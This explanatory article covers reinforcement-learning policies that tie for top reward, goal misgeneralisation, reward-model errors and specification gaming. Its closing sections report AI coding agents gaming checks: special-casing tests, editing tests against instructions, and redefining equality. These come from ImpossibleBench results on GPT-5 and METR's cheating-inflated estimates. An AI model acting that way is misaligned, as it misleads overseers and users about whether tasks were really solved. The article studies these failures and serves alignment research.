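# Selection among policies that tie for the highest reward

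## Rewards, policies and the set of best policies

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the results a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs, and language models that have already learned to predict text. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward usually only approximates it. Even a faultless reward may not single out one way of behaving, because several can earn the same highest score.

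A simulated mouse earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese, and in every training maze the cheese lies in the top-left corner. A policy of going to the cheese earns the same reward as a policy of going to the top-left corner and ignoring the cheese. Both produce the same route, so scores from these mazes cannot distinguish them, but the routes differ once the cheese is placed elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses nearly the same maze, except that the cheese is usually rather than always in the corner.

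### From rewards to expected return

A state is the system's situation at one moment, which here means the layout of the maze and the positions of the mouse and cheese. An action is a move the system can make, such as stepping left or staying put. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, including states that never occur in training. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are therefore different policies, even though they produce the same moves in every training maze.

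Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that reaches the cheese on its tenth move then has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.387, and a mouse that needs twenty moves has a return of 0.9¹⁹, about 0.135. Discounting makes the short route better than the long one.

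Mazes vary and policies can act at random, so one run is weak evidence of how good a policy is. The expected return V(π) is the average return of π over the training situations, each weighted by how often it occurs. A maze that never comes up in training does not affect V(π), whatever the policy would do there.

The training reward is the one the algorithm maximises, and V(π) always refers to it here. The intended reward would express what the designers want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two common origins of a training reward. Designers can write it as code, for instance by counting the software tests that a program passes. Or they can learn it from people by collecting choices between pairs of outcomes, fitting a neural network that predicts those choices, and deriving a reward from the network.

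*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a cleaning robot to show how the training reward can differ from the intended reward. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans all three rooms and a robot that skips only the kitchen both earn 2 in training, though they would earn 3 and 2 under the intended reward. The maze has no such gap, since the designers want the mouse to reach the cheese and reward it for exactly that. Policies can therefore tie under a correct reward as well as under an incomplete one.

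### The argmax as a set

Textbooks often write the aim of training as π* = argmax V(π), as if the expression named one policy. The maximum of V is a single number. The argmax is the set of all policies that reach that number, and the set may have one member or very many. With Π for the set of all policies under consideration, the optimal set is

Π* = {π in Π : V(π) = max V}

where max V is the highest expected return of any policy in Π. Training seldom hits the maximum exactly, so a looser set is useful too. For a margin ε of zero or more, the near-optimal set is

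Π_ε = {π in Π : V(π) ≥ max V − ε}

The table compares five policies in one maze without loops, where the shortest route to the top-left corner is ten moves. The fourth column gives the return after the cheese is moved to a different spot, also ten moves from the start but off the route to the corner. This version of the maze is not used in training.

| Policy | Moves to the cheese in training | Training return | Return with the cheese moved |
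|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to the cheese | 10 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| B: go to the corner and stay there | 10 | 0.387 | 0 |
| C: pause for one step, then go to the cheese | 11 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| D: follow the left-hand wall | 20 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| E: stand still | never | 0 | 0 |

The optimal set is {A, B}. With ε = 0.05, the threshold drops to about 0.337 and the near-optimal set is {A, B, C}. With ε = 0.3, the near-optimal set also includes D. With ε = 0.03, it contains only A and B, because C falls short of the maximum by about 0.039. In general, the optimal and near-optimal sets are the same when ε is smaller than the smallest positive shortfall. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves this for finite sets of actions, and the argument also applies to a finite list of policies.

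Policy C scores worse than B in training but far better once the cheese has moved. So we can't use a high training score to predict what a policy will do in a maze that wasn't used in training, and a wider margin can include better policies as well as worse ones.

When the numbers of states and actions are finite, at least one optimal policy exists. If there are several, they all have the same expected return from every starting state, a standard result that *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates. They can still visit different states, take different actions and differ widely in the spread of their returns, as Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a policy that always earns 1 ties with one that earns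 0 or 2 with equal probability, but people affected by the results may care a good deal which one is used.

Different policies can also tie by behaving identically on a task. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which several networks learned from the same recordings of an expert. The researchers verified that the networks behaved identically on the task, yet their internal representations differed. The cheese and corner policies likewise behave identically in the training mazes, so watching the mouse there doesn't reveal which of the two it has.

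### Goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from incompetence, such as a mouse getting stuck against a wall. A mouse that navigates a new maze to an empty corner has kept its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the policy must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In this definition, "goal" describes behaviour, and the network need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

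*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. The limits of the concept are harder to define. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition must exclude training rewards that never had much to do with the intended one, and specify how low the intended reward has to fall for the behaviour to count as hacking.

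The two literatures use the word "proxy" for different things. Skalse and colleagues use it for the training reward, the imperfect stand-in that the algorithm maximises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it for the goal that a policy may appear to pursue, such as reaching the corner, while the algorithm maximises something else. Both papers also use the same symbol for it, an R with a tilde. The terms "training reward" and "unintended goal" distinguish the two meanings.

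Abdel Sadek and colleagues also treat the argmax as a set to identify situations where an unintended goal does no harm, because every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the intended goal. This is true of a maze with the cheese in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, the maze is a distinguishing case, meaning that pursuing the unintended goal scores worse. Only such a maze can give a training signal against going to the corner.

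### Why a set needs a selection rule

Training ends with one network, which implements one policy. If the optimal set has several members, their scores are equal, so something other than the scores, called the selection rule, determines which member the network implements.

Mathematical models of ideal agents need an explicit rule for breaking ties. Marklund and colleagues, whose agent chooses a policy from the argmax, number all possible distributions over outcomes in a fixed order. The agent takes the optimal distribution that comes first, then the lowest-numbered policy that produces it. The numbering has nothing to do with reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead treat training as a process that returns an arbitrary member of the near-optimal set, and ask only whether that set could contain a misgeneralising policy. Their approach can show that misgeneralisation is possible, but it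 doesn't estimate how often it happens.

No deterministic rule can choose between tied options from their scores alone and still treat them alike. Suppose a rule sees only the list "A 0.387, B 0.387" and answers A. Swapping the two names leaves the content of the list unchanged, so a deterministic rule must answer A again, but a rule that treats the options alike must follow the swap and answer B. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) proves the general version for rules that must rank any finite set of options without ties. If even one possible input is symmetric between two options, no deterministic rule of this kind can treat all options alike. Voting theory has long faced the same obstacle. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) notes that in an election with two voters and two candidates, no rule that always names one winner can treat both voters and both candidates equally.

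Feys lists four responses to a tie: leave it standing, let the identity of the options matter, pick at random, or bring in outside data. A training run that must produce a single policy can't leave the tie standing. The fixed numbering used by Marklund and colleagues lets the identity of the options matter. Real training combines the last two responses. Shah and colleagues write that when two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training, which one emerges depends on random effects, such as the parameters' starting values, and on inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

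The proof shows that equal scores cannot settle the choice between A and B, but not that the choice is random. Although A and B score the same, a fixed position and the look of a piece of cheese are quite different things for a network to learn, and one may be much easier than the other. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn unintended goals that depend on simpler features or bring reward more often along the way. If they are right, someone who knows the network may be able to predict the outcome of a tie fairly well, while someone who knows only the reward may not.

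Designers can also build a selection rule into the objective, commonly by subtracting a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a weight τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that for any positive τ exactly one policy is optimal under the penalised objective. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the action's reward. Two actions with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the reference policy alone determines the split between them. If the reference policy chose one of them three times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too. The penalty generally reduces the original return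 that the optimal policy earns.

The reward determines which policies are best, and something else selects one of them. Some cases of goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming arise from that selection, but others may come from the reward itself. In the maze, A and B earn the same reward, and only one of them ignores the cheese. The robot that skips the kitchen is also a case of selection among tied policies. The racing boat may be different. If circling earned more than finishing the course, no rule for choosing among the highest-reward policies could have helped. Designers need to know how much of each failure comes from the choice among ties to decide whether to work on the reward or on whatever selects between policies with equal rewards.

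This account may also be a poor description of training, because the argmax compares every policy in Π and no training run does that. Skalse and colleagues take "optimising" to mean a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher reward but is not guaranteed to reach the maximum. That search may stop well outside the optimal set, and the resulting policy may itself carry out a limited search when it acts. Whether ties at the maximum explain anything about such a system is a separate question from whether they explain the mouse in the corner.

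## Where ties come from and what a learned reward does to them

The mouse that heads for the cheese ties with the mouse that heads for the corner because no training maze puts the cheese anywhere else. Ties also arise when a pass-or-fail reward gives every passing answer the same score, when two routes are equally long, or when two networks compute the same moves in different ways. The cause matters because changing the reward by a thousandth breaks some ties, while no change to the reward can break others.

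### Situations that training never reaches

Suppose training always begins in the same place, and the best route from there never enters four of the states, each of which offers four actions. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, must still specify an action for each of those four states. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to do this, and all 256 policies follow the same route and earn the same return. Twenty such states would give 4²⁰ policies, about 1.1 trillion, and policies that act at random in the unvisited states add infinitely many more.

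Some of these states lie off the best route, but a different policy could enter them. An algorithm that tries random moves will probably reach them early in training and may learn sensible actions there. Exploration can't take the mouse into a maze that the designers never built, so the mouse's behavior there depends on how its network generalizes from what it learned elsewhere.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical study of how optimal policies respond to changes in the reward, requires an optimal policy to take a best action in every state, including states it never enters. Many of the 256 policies could fail this stricter definition. But training maximises the return from the starting position, which is the same for all of them, so it cannot rule any of them out.

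### Coarse rewards and equal routes

A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail is the same for everything that passes. Suppose a language model earns 1 for the correct final answer to a mathematics problem and nothing for its working. Xu points out that every line of reasoning ending in the right answer then earns the same reward, even if the model guessed the answer and made up a justification afterwards. A short correct solution also ties with a long one, and a correct solution in the format the user asked for ties with one that ignores it. Designers may care about these differences, but none of them affects the reward.

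Other ties are part of the intended reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and lists six players who won a singles or doubles title. Any of the six names is a complete answer, so a training reward that ranked them would be less accurate than one that left them tied.

Routes can also tie because of geometry. If the mouse must cross an open room to reach cheese five squares up and five squares to the left, every shortest route has ten moves, five up and five left in some order. There are 252 such routes, each with a return of 0.387. Unlike the policies that differ only in unvisited states, these routes pass through different squares, so a reward or penalty on a single square could give some of them a higher return than others.

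### Different networks with the same behaviour

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* also reports that combining its networks, which behaved identically on a task but differed internally, produced a policy that coped better with changed conditions than the individual networks did. If the networks had all still agreed under those conditions, combining them would have made no difference. At least some of them must therefore have behaved differently once the conditions changed, so they tied in training partly because training did not cover those conditions.

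If two networks behave identically everywhere, they tie under any reward based on behaviour. Their internal differences could still matter to someone who wants to inspect or retrain them.

### Why some ties are fragile

A mouse can move between two rooms. At each step it either stays or crosses to the other room. The reward is 0.1 for staying in the left room, −0.8 for crossing from left to right, 0.2 for staying in the right room, and 1.1 for crossing back. The discount factor is 0.9, and training begins equally often in each room. A mouse that stays on the left forever has a return of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1. A mouse that starts on the left and keeps crossing gets a discounted reward of −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19 on each round trip, so its return is 0.19 ÷ (1 − 0.81), which is also 1. All four deterministic policies have a return of 1 from the left room and 2 from the right.

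These numbers follow a recipe from Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*. Choose any value v(s) for each state s, and set the reward for taking action a there to

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Every action is then optimal in every state, and Batra proves that no other reward with the same values does this. In the two rooms, the recipe allows a choice of only two numbers, while a reward consists of four. Someone who picked all four without aiming for a complete tie would almost certainly not produce one.

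If the reward for staying on the left rises from 0.1 to 0.101, the only policy that is still optimal is to stay on the left and cross back from the right. It earns 1.01 starting in the left room and 2.009 starting in the right, and each of the other three policies earns less from at least one of the rooms.

If training always begins on the left instead, the best mouse never enters the right-hand room. Two policies then tie, one that would stay in that room if it were there and one that would cross back. Changing the rewards cannot break this tie, because both policies take the same actions on every run and so collect the same rewards. A large enough change could make a third policy better than both, but the two would still tie with each other.

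Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can remove actions from a tie for optimal, but a small enough change can't add an action that was clearly worse. This is because small changes in reward have limited effects on returns. If no reward changes by more than δ, the best return available after any given action changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, this is 10δ, so the gap between two actions can close by at most 20δ. In the ten-move maze, pausing for one step at the start lowers the return by about 0.039, so the rewards would have to change by at least 0.0019 before pausing could be as good as moving.

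The optimal set grows at the exact point where two options become equally good. Suppose two doors are equally good except for a bonus on the right-hand one, and the designers gradually raise that bonus from below zero to above it. At first only the left door is optimal, at zero both are, and above zero only the right one is. Just before the bonus reaches zero, the right door is already almost as good as the left, so it is in the near-optimal set for any reasonable margin.

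Behaviour can change abruptly when the set of optimal actions shrinks. If a policy picks evenly among 100 tied actions and a tiny change in reward leaves only one of them optimal, 99% of its probability moves to that action. Designers can make use of this sensitivity. In Xu's example of a length penalty, correct solutions of 200 and 2,000 words both score 1 before the penalty. Subtracting a millionth of a point per word lowers their scores to 0.9998 and 0.998, and only the shortest correct solutions remain optimal.

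Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward, though the change can still be steep. The formula for the KL penalty multiplies an action's probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the action's reward and τ is the penalty weight. A reward difference of 0.01 between two actions therefore multiplies the odds between them by about 1.1 when τ is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when τ is 0.001. With the smaller τ, the result is close to the sudden jump that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

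### What human comparisons leave undecided

Rewards that people write as code often use only a few distinct values, which makes exact ties common. A reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, can output almost any number. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer the second answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

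P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 3, it predicts that people will choose the second 88% of the time, as it does for scores of 101 and 103. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. The constant doesn't affect the choice among answers to that prompt, but it makes the median of several reward models' scores meaningless, since each model may have a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

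*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much else the data leave open, for several kinds of data and assuming an unlimited supply. For each kind, it determines which rewards would have produced exactly the same data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all of those rewards lead to the same result.

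Potential shaping is a change to the reward that often goes undetected. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a run, each state's number is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

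| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole runs from the starting states | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start, and rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches | At least the overall scale, and in some environments much more than that |
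| A policy that takes every optimal action with some probability | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Comparisons with errors are more informative here than error-free ones. People probably see a bigger difference between two answers when they choose the better one 88% of the time than when they choose it 55% of the time, while error-free choices show only which answer is better. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a safe action is worth 1 and a gamble gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, so the gamble is better on average, at 1.5. If the best outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would average only 0.75 and the safe action would be better.

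Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the ambiguity is harmless if the designers want an optimal policy for the environment where they collected the data, though error-free comparisons are an exception. This may not hold in a different environment. When rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, many kinds of data determine only the average reward over the action's possible next states. If the action has different consequences in the new environment, rewards that fit the old data perfectly can give it any average value there, so the data don't limit how wrong the learned reward could be for that action.

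*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) studies how to infer a reward from the behaviour of a decision-maker who chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. It shows that, for rewards that depend on the current state and action, a change to the reward leaves the behaviour the same exactly when it adds c(s) − γ × (expected c of the next state), for some function c. The logarithm of the observed action probabilities is one of the rewards that produce the same behaviour. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in return between two policies without knowing which reward is the true one. To select one of these rewards, they need an extra convention, such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state.

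*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to infinite sets of states and actions. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, it also shows that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error measure gives little importance to combinations of weights that barely affect the fit, so a small error doesn't mean that every weight is accurate.

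### Reward models that fit equally well

Many of these theorems assume unlimited data from people whose mistakes follow an exact formula. Real comparison data are finite and cover only some kinds of answer, so many more reward models can fit the data equally well but score other kinds of answer differently.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement using language models that are small by current standards. They trained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. From each of these models they made five reward models per task, again with different seeds. On the two tasks that used human comparisons, summarising posts and helpful dialogue, the 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

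The researchers then had a language model write sixteen answers to each prompt and picked the one each reward model scored highest. Two reward models built on different pretraining runs had different top answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random picks would have differed about 94% of the time, so the reward models had a good deal in common. Some of the disagreement may also have been harmless, since sixteen answers from one model can include several that are equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs scored the top answers significantly lower than the model that ranked them first. When the researchers trained a policy against one reward model, the disagreement grew, especially under a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

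*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment (2025)* describes a way to measure such disagreement that takes less compute. The researchers partly trained one reward model, attached nine more output layers to it, and compared the ten scores for each answer. Since the ten models share most of their network, the spread in their scores probably understates how much separately pretrained models would differ.

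The choice of starting model also has a systematic effect on a reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The language models themselves showed the same difference before any reward training.

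Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical settings, to see whether more data would remove the gap. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially in their experiments, but that number does not seem to be general. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. An earlier pair of reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

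Among reward models that fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends partly on the random seeds and partly, in a predictable way, on the starting model. A policy trained on that reward model will be affected by the result, even if the people who labelled the comparisons had no view on love and freedom.

### How errors decide between equal answers

A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still give equally good answers different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues distinguish discriminative ability, the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score, from specificity, the probability that two equally good answers get the same score within a stated tolerance.

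Suppose the quality of answers comes in whole steps, and the error in each score is always less than half a step. A better answer then always scores higher than a worse one, so the reward model makes no mistakes on any test that compares answers of different quality. But it will almost never give two equally good answers the same score. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, 81% of equally good pairs get scores more than a tenth of a step apart.

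Actual reward models make larger errors than that. On the Wimbledon question, the widely used model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock had not won one, but he got −18.8, a higher score than Farah's. Most benchmarks would miss the 18-point gap between the two correct names because they test only pairs with a better and a worse answer. *RewardBench 2 (2025)* includes a set of questions, called "Ties", that have several right answers. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This is meant to ensure that training pushes more strongly towards correct answers in general than towards particular correct answers.

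Viswanathan and colleagues measured both abilities on those questions. They counted two scores as equal when the scores differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that prompt. They also tested a method that groups similar scores and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original scores | Specificity, original scores | Discriminative ability, grouped scores | Specificity, grouped scores |
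|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four original models separate right from wrong answers well, yet they give different scores to more than half of the equally good pairs.

When several answers are equally good, maximising a learned reward selects the one whose score has the largest error. Suppose each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest error averages about 2.5σ among 100 answers and about 3.2σ among 1,000, so the selected answer appears much better than the average one even though they are equally good.

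Errors can also hide real differences. If an added answer is truly better than the other 100 by σ and has an error of its own, it gets the top score only about 8% of the time. An answer that is better by 3σ gets it about two-thirds of the time. A reward model can therefore find large improvements reliably while its choices among good answers depend mostly on error.

Independent errors would favour a different kind of answer on each prompt, so a policy could learn little from them that carried over to other prompts. Real errors often follow patterns, such as a higher score for a certain style, and a policy can learn a pattern and apply it everywhere. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by planting a pattern in their comparison pairs. In most pairs, one answer was correct and the other wrong. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the tie was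 broken in favour of the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

When those pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy came to hedge excessively. It answered a riddle with a sentence full of "possibly", and the number of tasks it completed correctly rose at first, then fell. With 10%, performance also declined, but the hedging was less obviously excessive. A policy trained on grouped scores from the 20% mixture hedged less and gave the riddle a plain answer. The planted preference was artificial, but the experiment shows that a reward which consistently breaks ties in one direction can go beyond choosing among good answers and, if pushed far enough, lower the intended reward.

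Common training algorithms make this easier because they adjust the policy according to how each answer's score compares with a baseline, such as the batch average. If all eight answers in a batch are correct and the reward is pass or fail, every score equals the average, so the scores don't change the policy. A reward model will score some of the eight above the average and some below it. If the answers are equally good, the policy then changes only because of the reward model's errors.

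Averaging several reward models reduces independent errors. With five models, the winner's average error among 100 equal answers falls from 2.5σ to about 1.1σ. But *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment (2026)* notes that reward models made from the same base model may develop correlated errors, and averaging cannot remove the errors they share. If half of the error variance is shared, five models reduce the winner's error only to about 1.9σ, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 1.8σ. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. Even with combined reward models, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality.

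Averaging doesn't bring back the ties either, since an average of real numbers is another real number. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four slightly different scores from the same reward model and found no general gain in specificity. Their grouping method uses the variation among such scores to estimate how uncertain each one is, then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount. In training runs with four reward models, grouped scores did better than the originals by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never did significantly worse. All the runs used one language model and one training algorithm, so it is too early to say how general the benefit is. The table also shows that grouping sometimes puts a right answer and a wrong one together.

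Neither method affects ties between policies that differ only in situations that training never reaches. Such policies respond identically to every training prompt, so they have the same expected score under any reward model, however large its errors.

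## Which failures the reward decides and which the choice among ties decides

Whether a better selection rule could have prevented a failure depends on how the optimal set Π* overlaps with T, the set of policies that perform well enough under the intended reward once the system is in use. The designers set the threshold for "well enough". If every policy in Π* is also in T, the optimal set is all good and any selection rule gives an acceptable result. If only some are, the optimal set is mixed and the selection rule determines whether the result is acceptable. If none are, the optimal set is all bad and no choice among the optimal policies gives an acceptable result.

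Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot, whose owner values each of three rooms at 1, can illustrate each possibility. Suppose the owner accepts any policy with an intended return of at least 2, and the designers are considering three training rewards.

| Policy | Intended return | Reward for attic and bedroom | Reward for attic | Reward for attic, minus 0.1 per room cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
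| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Clean attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clean bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Clean attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the reward for attic and bedroom, two policies tie at 2 and the owner accepts both, so the optimal set is all good. With the reward for the attic, three policies tie at 1. The owner rejects the one that cleans only the attic, so the optimal set is mixed. If this reward also subtracts 0.1 per room cleaned, perhaps to save battery power, cleaning only the attic becomes the sole optimum and the optimal set is all bad. The classification depends on the owner's standard. If the owner insists on three clean rooms, the reward for attic and bedroom also has a mixed optimal set.

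A failure can also be measured. Let U(π) be the intended return of policy π in deployment. If training selects π from the optimal set, its shortfall from the best possible policy splits into two parts:

max U over Π − U(π) = (max U over Π − max U over Π*) + (max U over Π* − U(π))

The first bracket is the loss due to the reward, and the second is the loss due to selection. A robot that cleans only the attic falls short by 2 under either reward. Under the reward for the attic, the whole loss comes from selection, because cleaning all three rooms was also optimal. Under the reward with the battery charge, the whole loss comes from the reward. The designers therefore need a different repair in each case, even though the owner finds the same two rooms dirty.

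### Goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward

Suppose the designers of the cheese maze accept any return above 0.3 once the cheese has moved. T then contains the policy of going to the cheese and the policy of pausing first, but not the policy of going to the corner. The optimal set is mixed because it contains both the cheese policy and the corner policy, so it is a failure of selection if the mouse ends up in an empty corner.

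The same holds for any correct reward, provided that one policy can be best in every situation, inside and outside training. That policy earns the maximum reward in training, so it belongs to Π*. If any policy belongs to T, this one does too, so Π* contains at least one good policy. A policy from Π* that pursues the wrong goal is then chosen only because of the selection rule.

### Exploits that tie and exploits that win

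Specification gaming can come from the reward or from the choice among ties. An equal-scoring exploit is an unwanted behaviour that earns exactly as much training reward as the wanted one, so the optimal set contains both good and bad policies, and the choice among them decides whether the failure occurs. A higher-scoring exploit earns more than any wanted behaviour, so every optimal policy is bad however ties are broken.

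The same exploit can tie with honest work on one task and outscore it on another. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It can solve the problem honestly, or it can special-case the tests with a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both approaches earn 1 if an honest program can pass every test. But if one of the tests is wrong and no correct program can pass it, special-casing still earns 1 while honest work earns 0.

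Training sets can contain both kinds of task. Suppose five of 100 tasks have a faulty test and an agent can solve the other 95. If the agent is always honest, it averages 0.95. If it special-cases all 100 tasks, or only the five with faulty tests, it averages 1. The reward therefore rules out the fully honest policy, and the choice between the two tied policies determines whether the agent also cheats on tasks where cheating gains nothing.

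The two kinds of failure also need penalties of different sizes. If the designers can detect special-casing, a penalty of 0.01 makes honesty the only optimal choice on the 95 sound tasks, but on the five faulty ones the penalty would have to exceed 1. Small errors in a reward can also break a tie in favor of an exploit. If a reward model adds 0.01 for a certain style, an exploit in that style that would otherwise have tied scores higher.

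When tasks are well checked, exploits can add little to the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a benchmark of 642 programming tasks. Frontier models solve about 99% of them, and every task has been solved by at least one of these models, so cheating could raise their scores by only about one percentage point. The earlier version's grader couldn't apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same file. Two models lost credit for 44 runs as a result, and a repaired grader restored it.

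An honest solution may also exist but be too difficult for the agent. If training could not produce a policy that solves the task honestly, an exploit earns more reward than any honest policy it could produce. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long people need. The estimate was about 11 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers the measurement especially uncertain, but the gap suggests that cheating passed long tasks on which honest work would often have failed.

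### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They had a language model alter the tests in two established sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, for example by requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the specification implies 4. A "conflicting" change adds a second test that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects, they discarded any altered task that the original correct fix still passed, which left 349 tasks of each kind.

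Models could see and edit the tests. The standard prompt told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to write code to get around it. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated.

| Altered tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser prompt | 66% |
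| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt and an option to stop and call for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser prompt | 92% |

Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote special cases for them, counted calls to a function so that it could return two different outputs for the same input, or redefined equality so that a value matched anything. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

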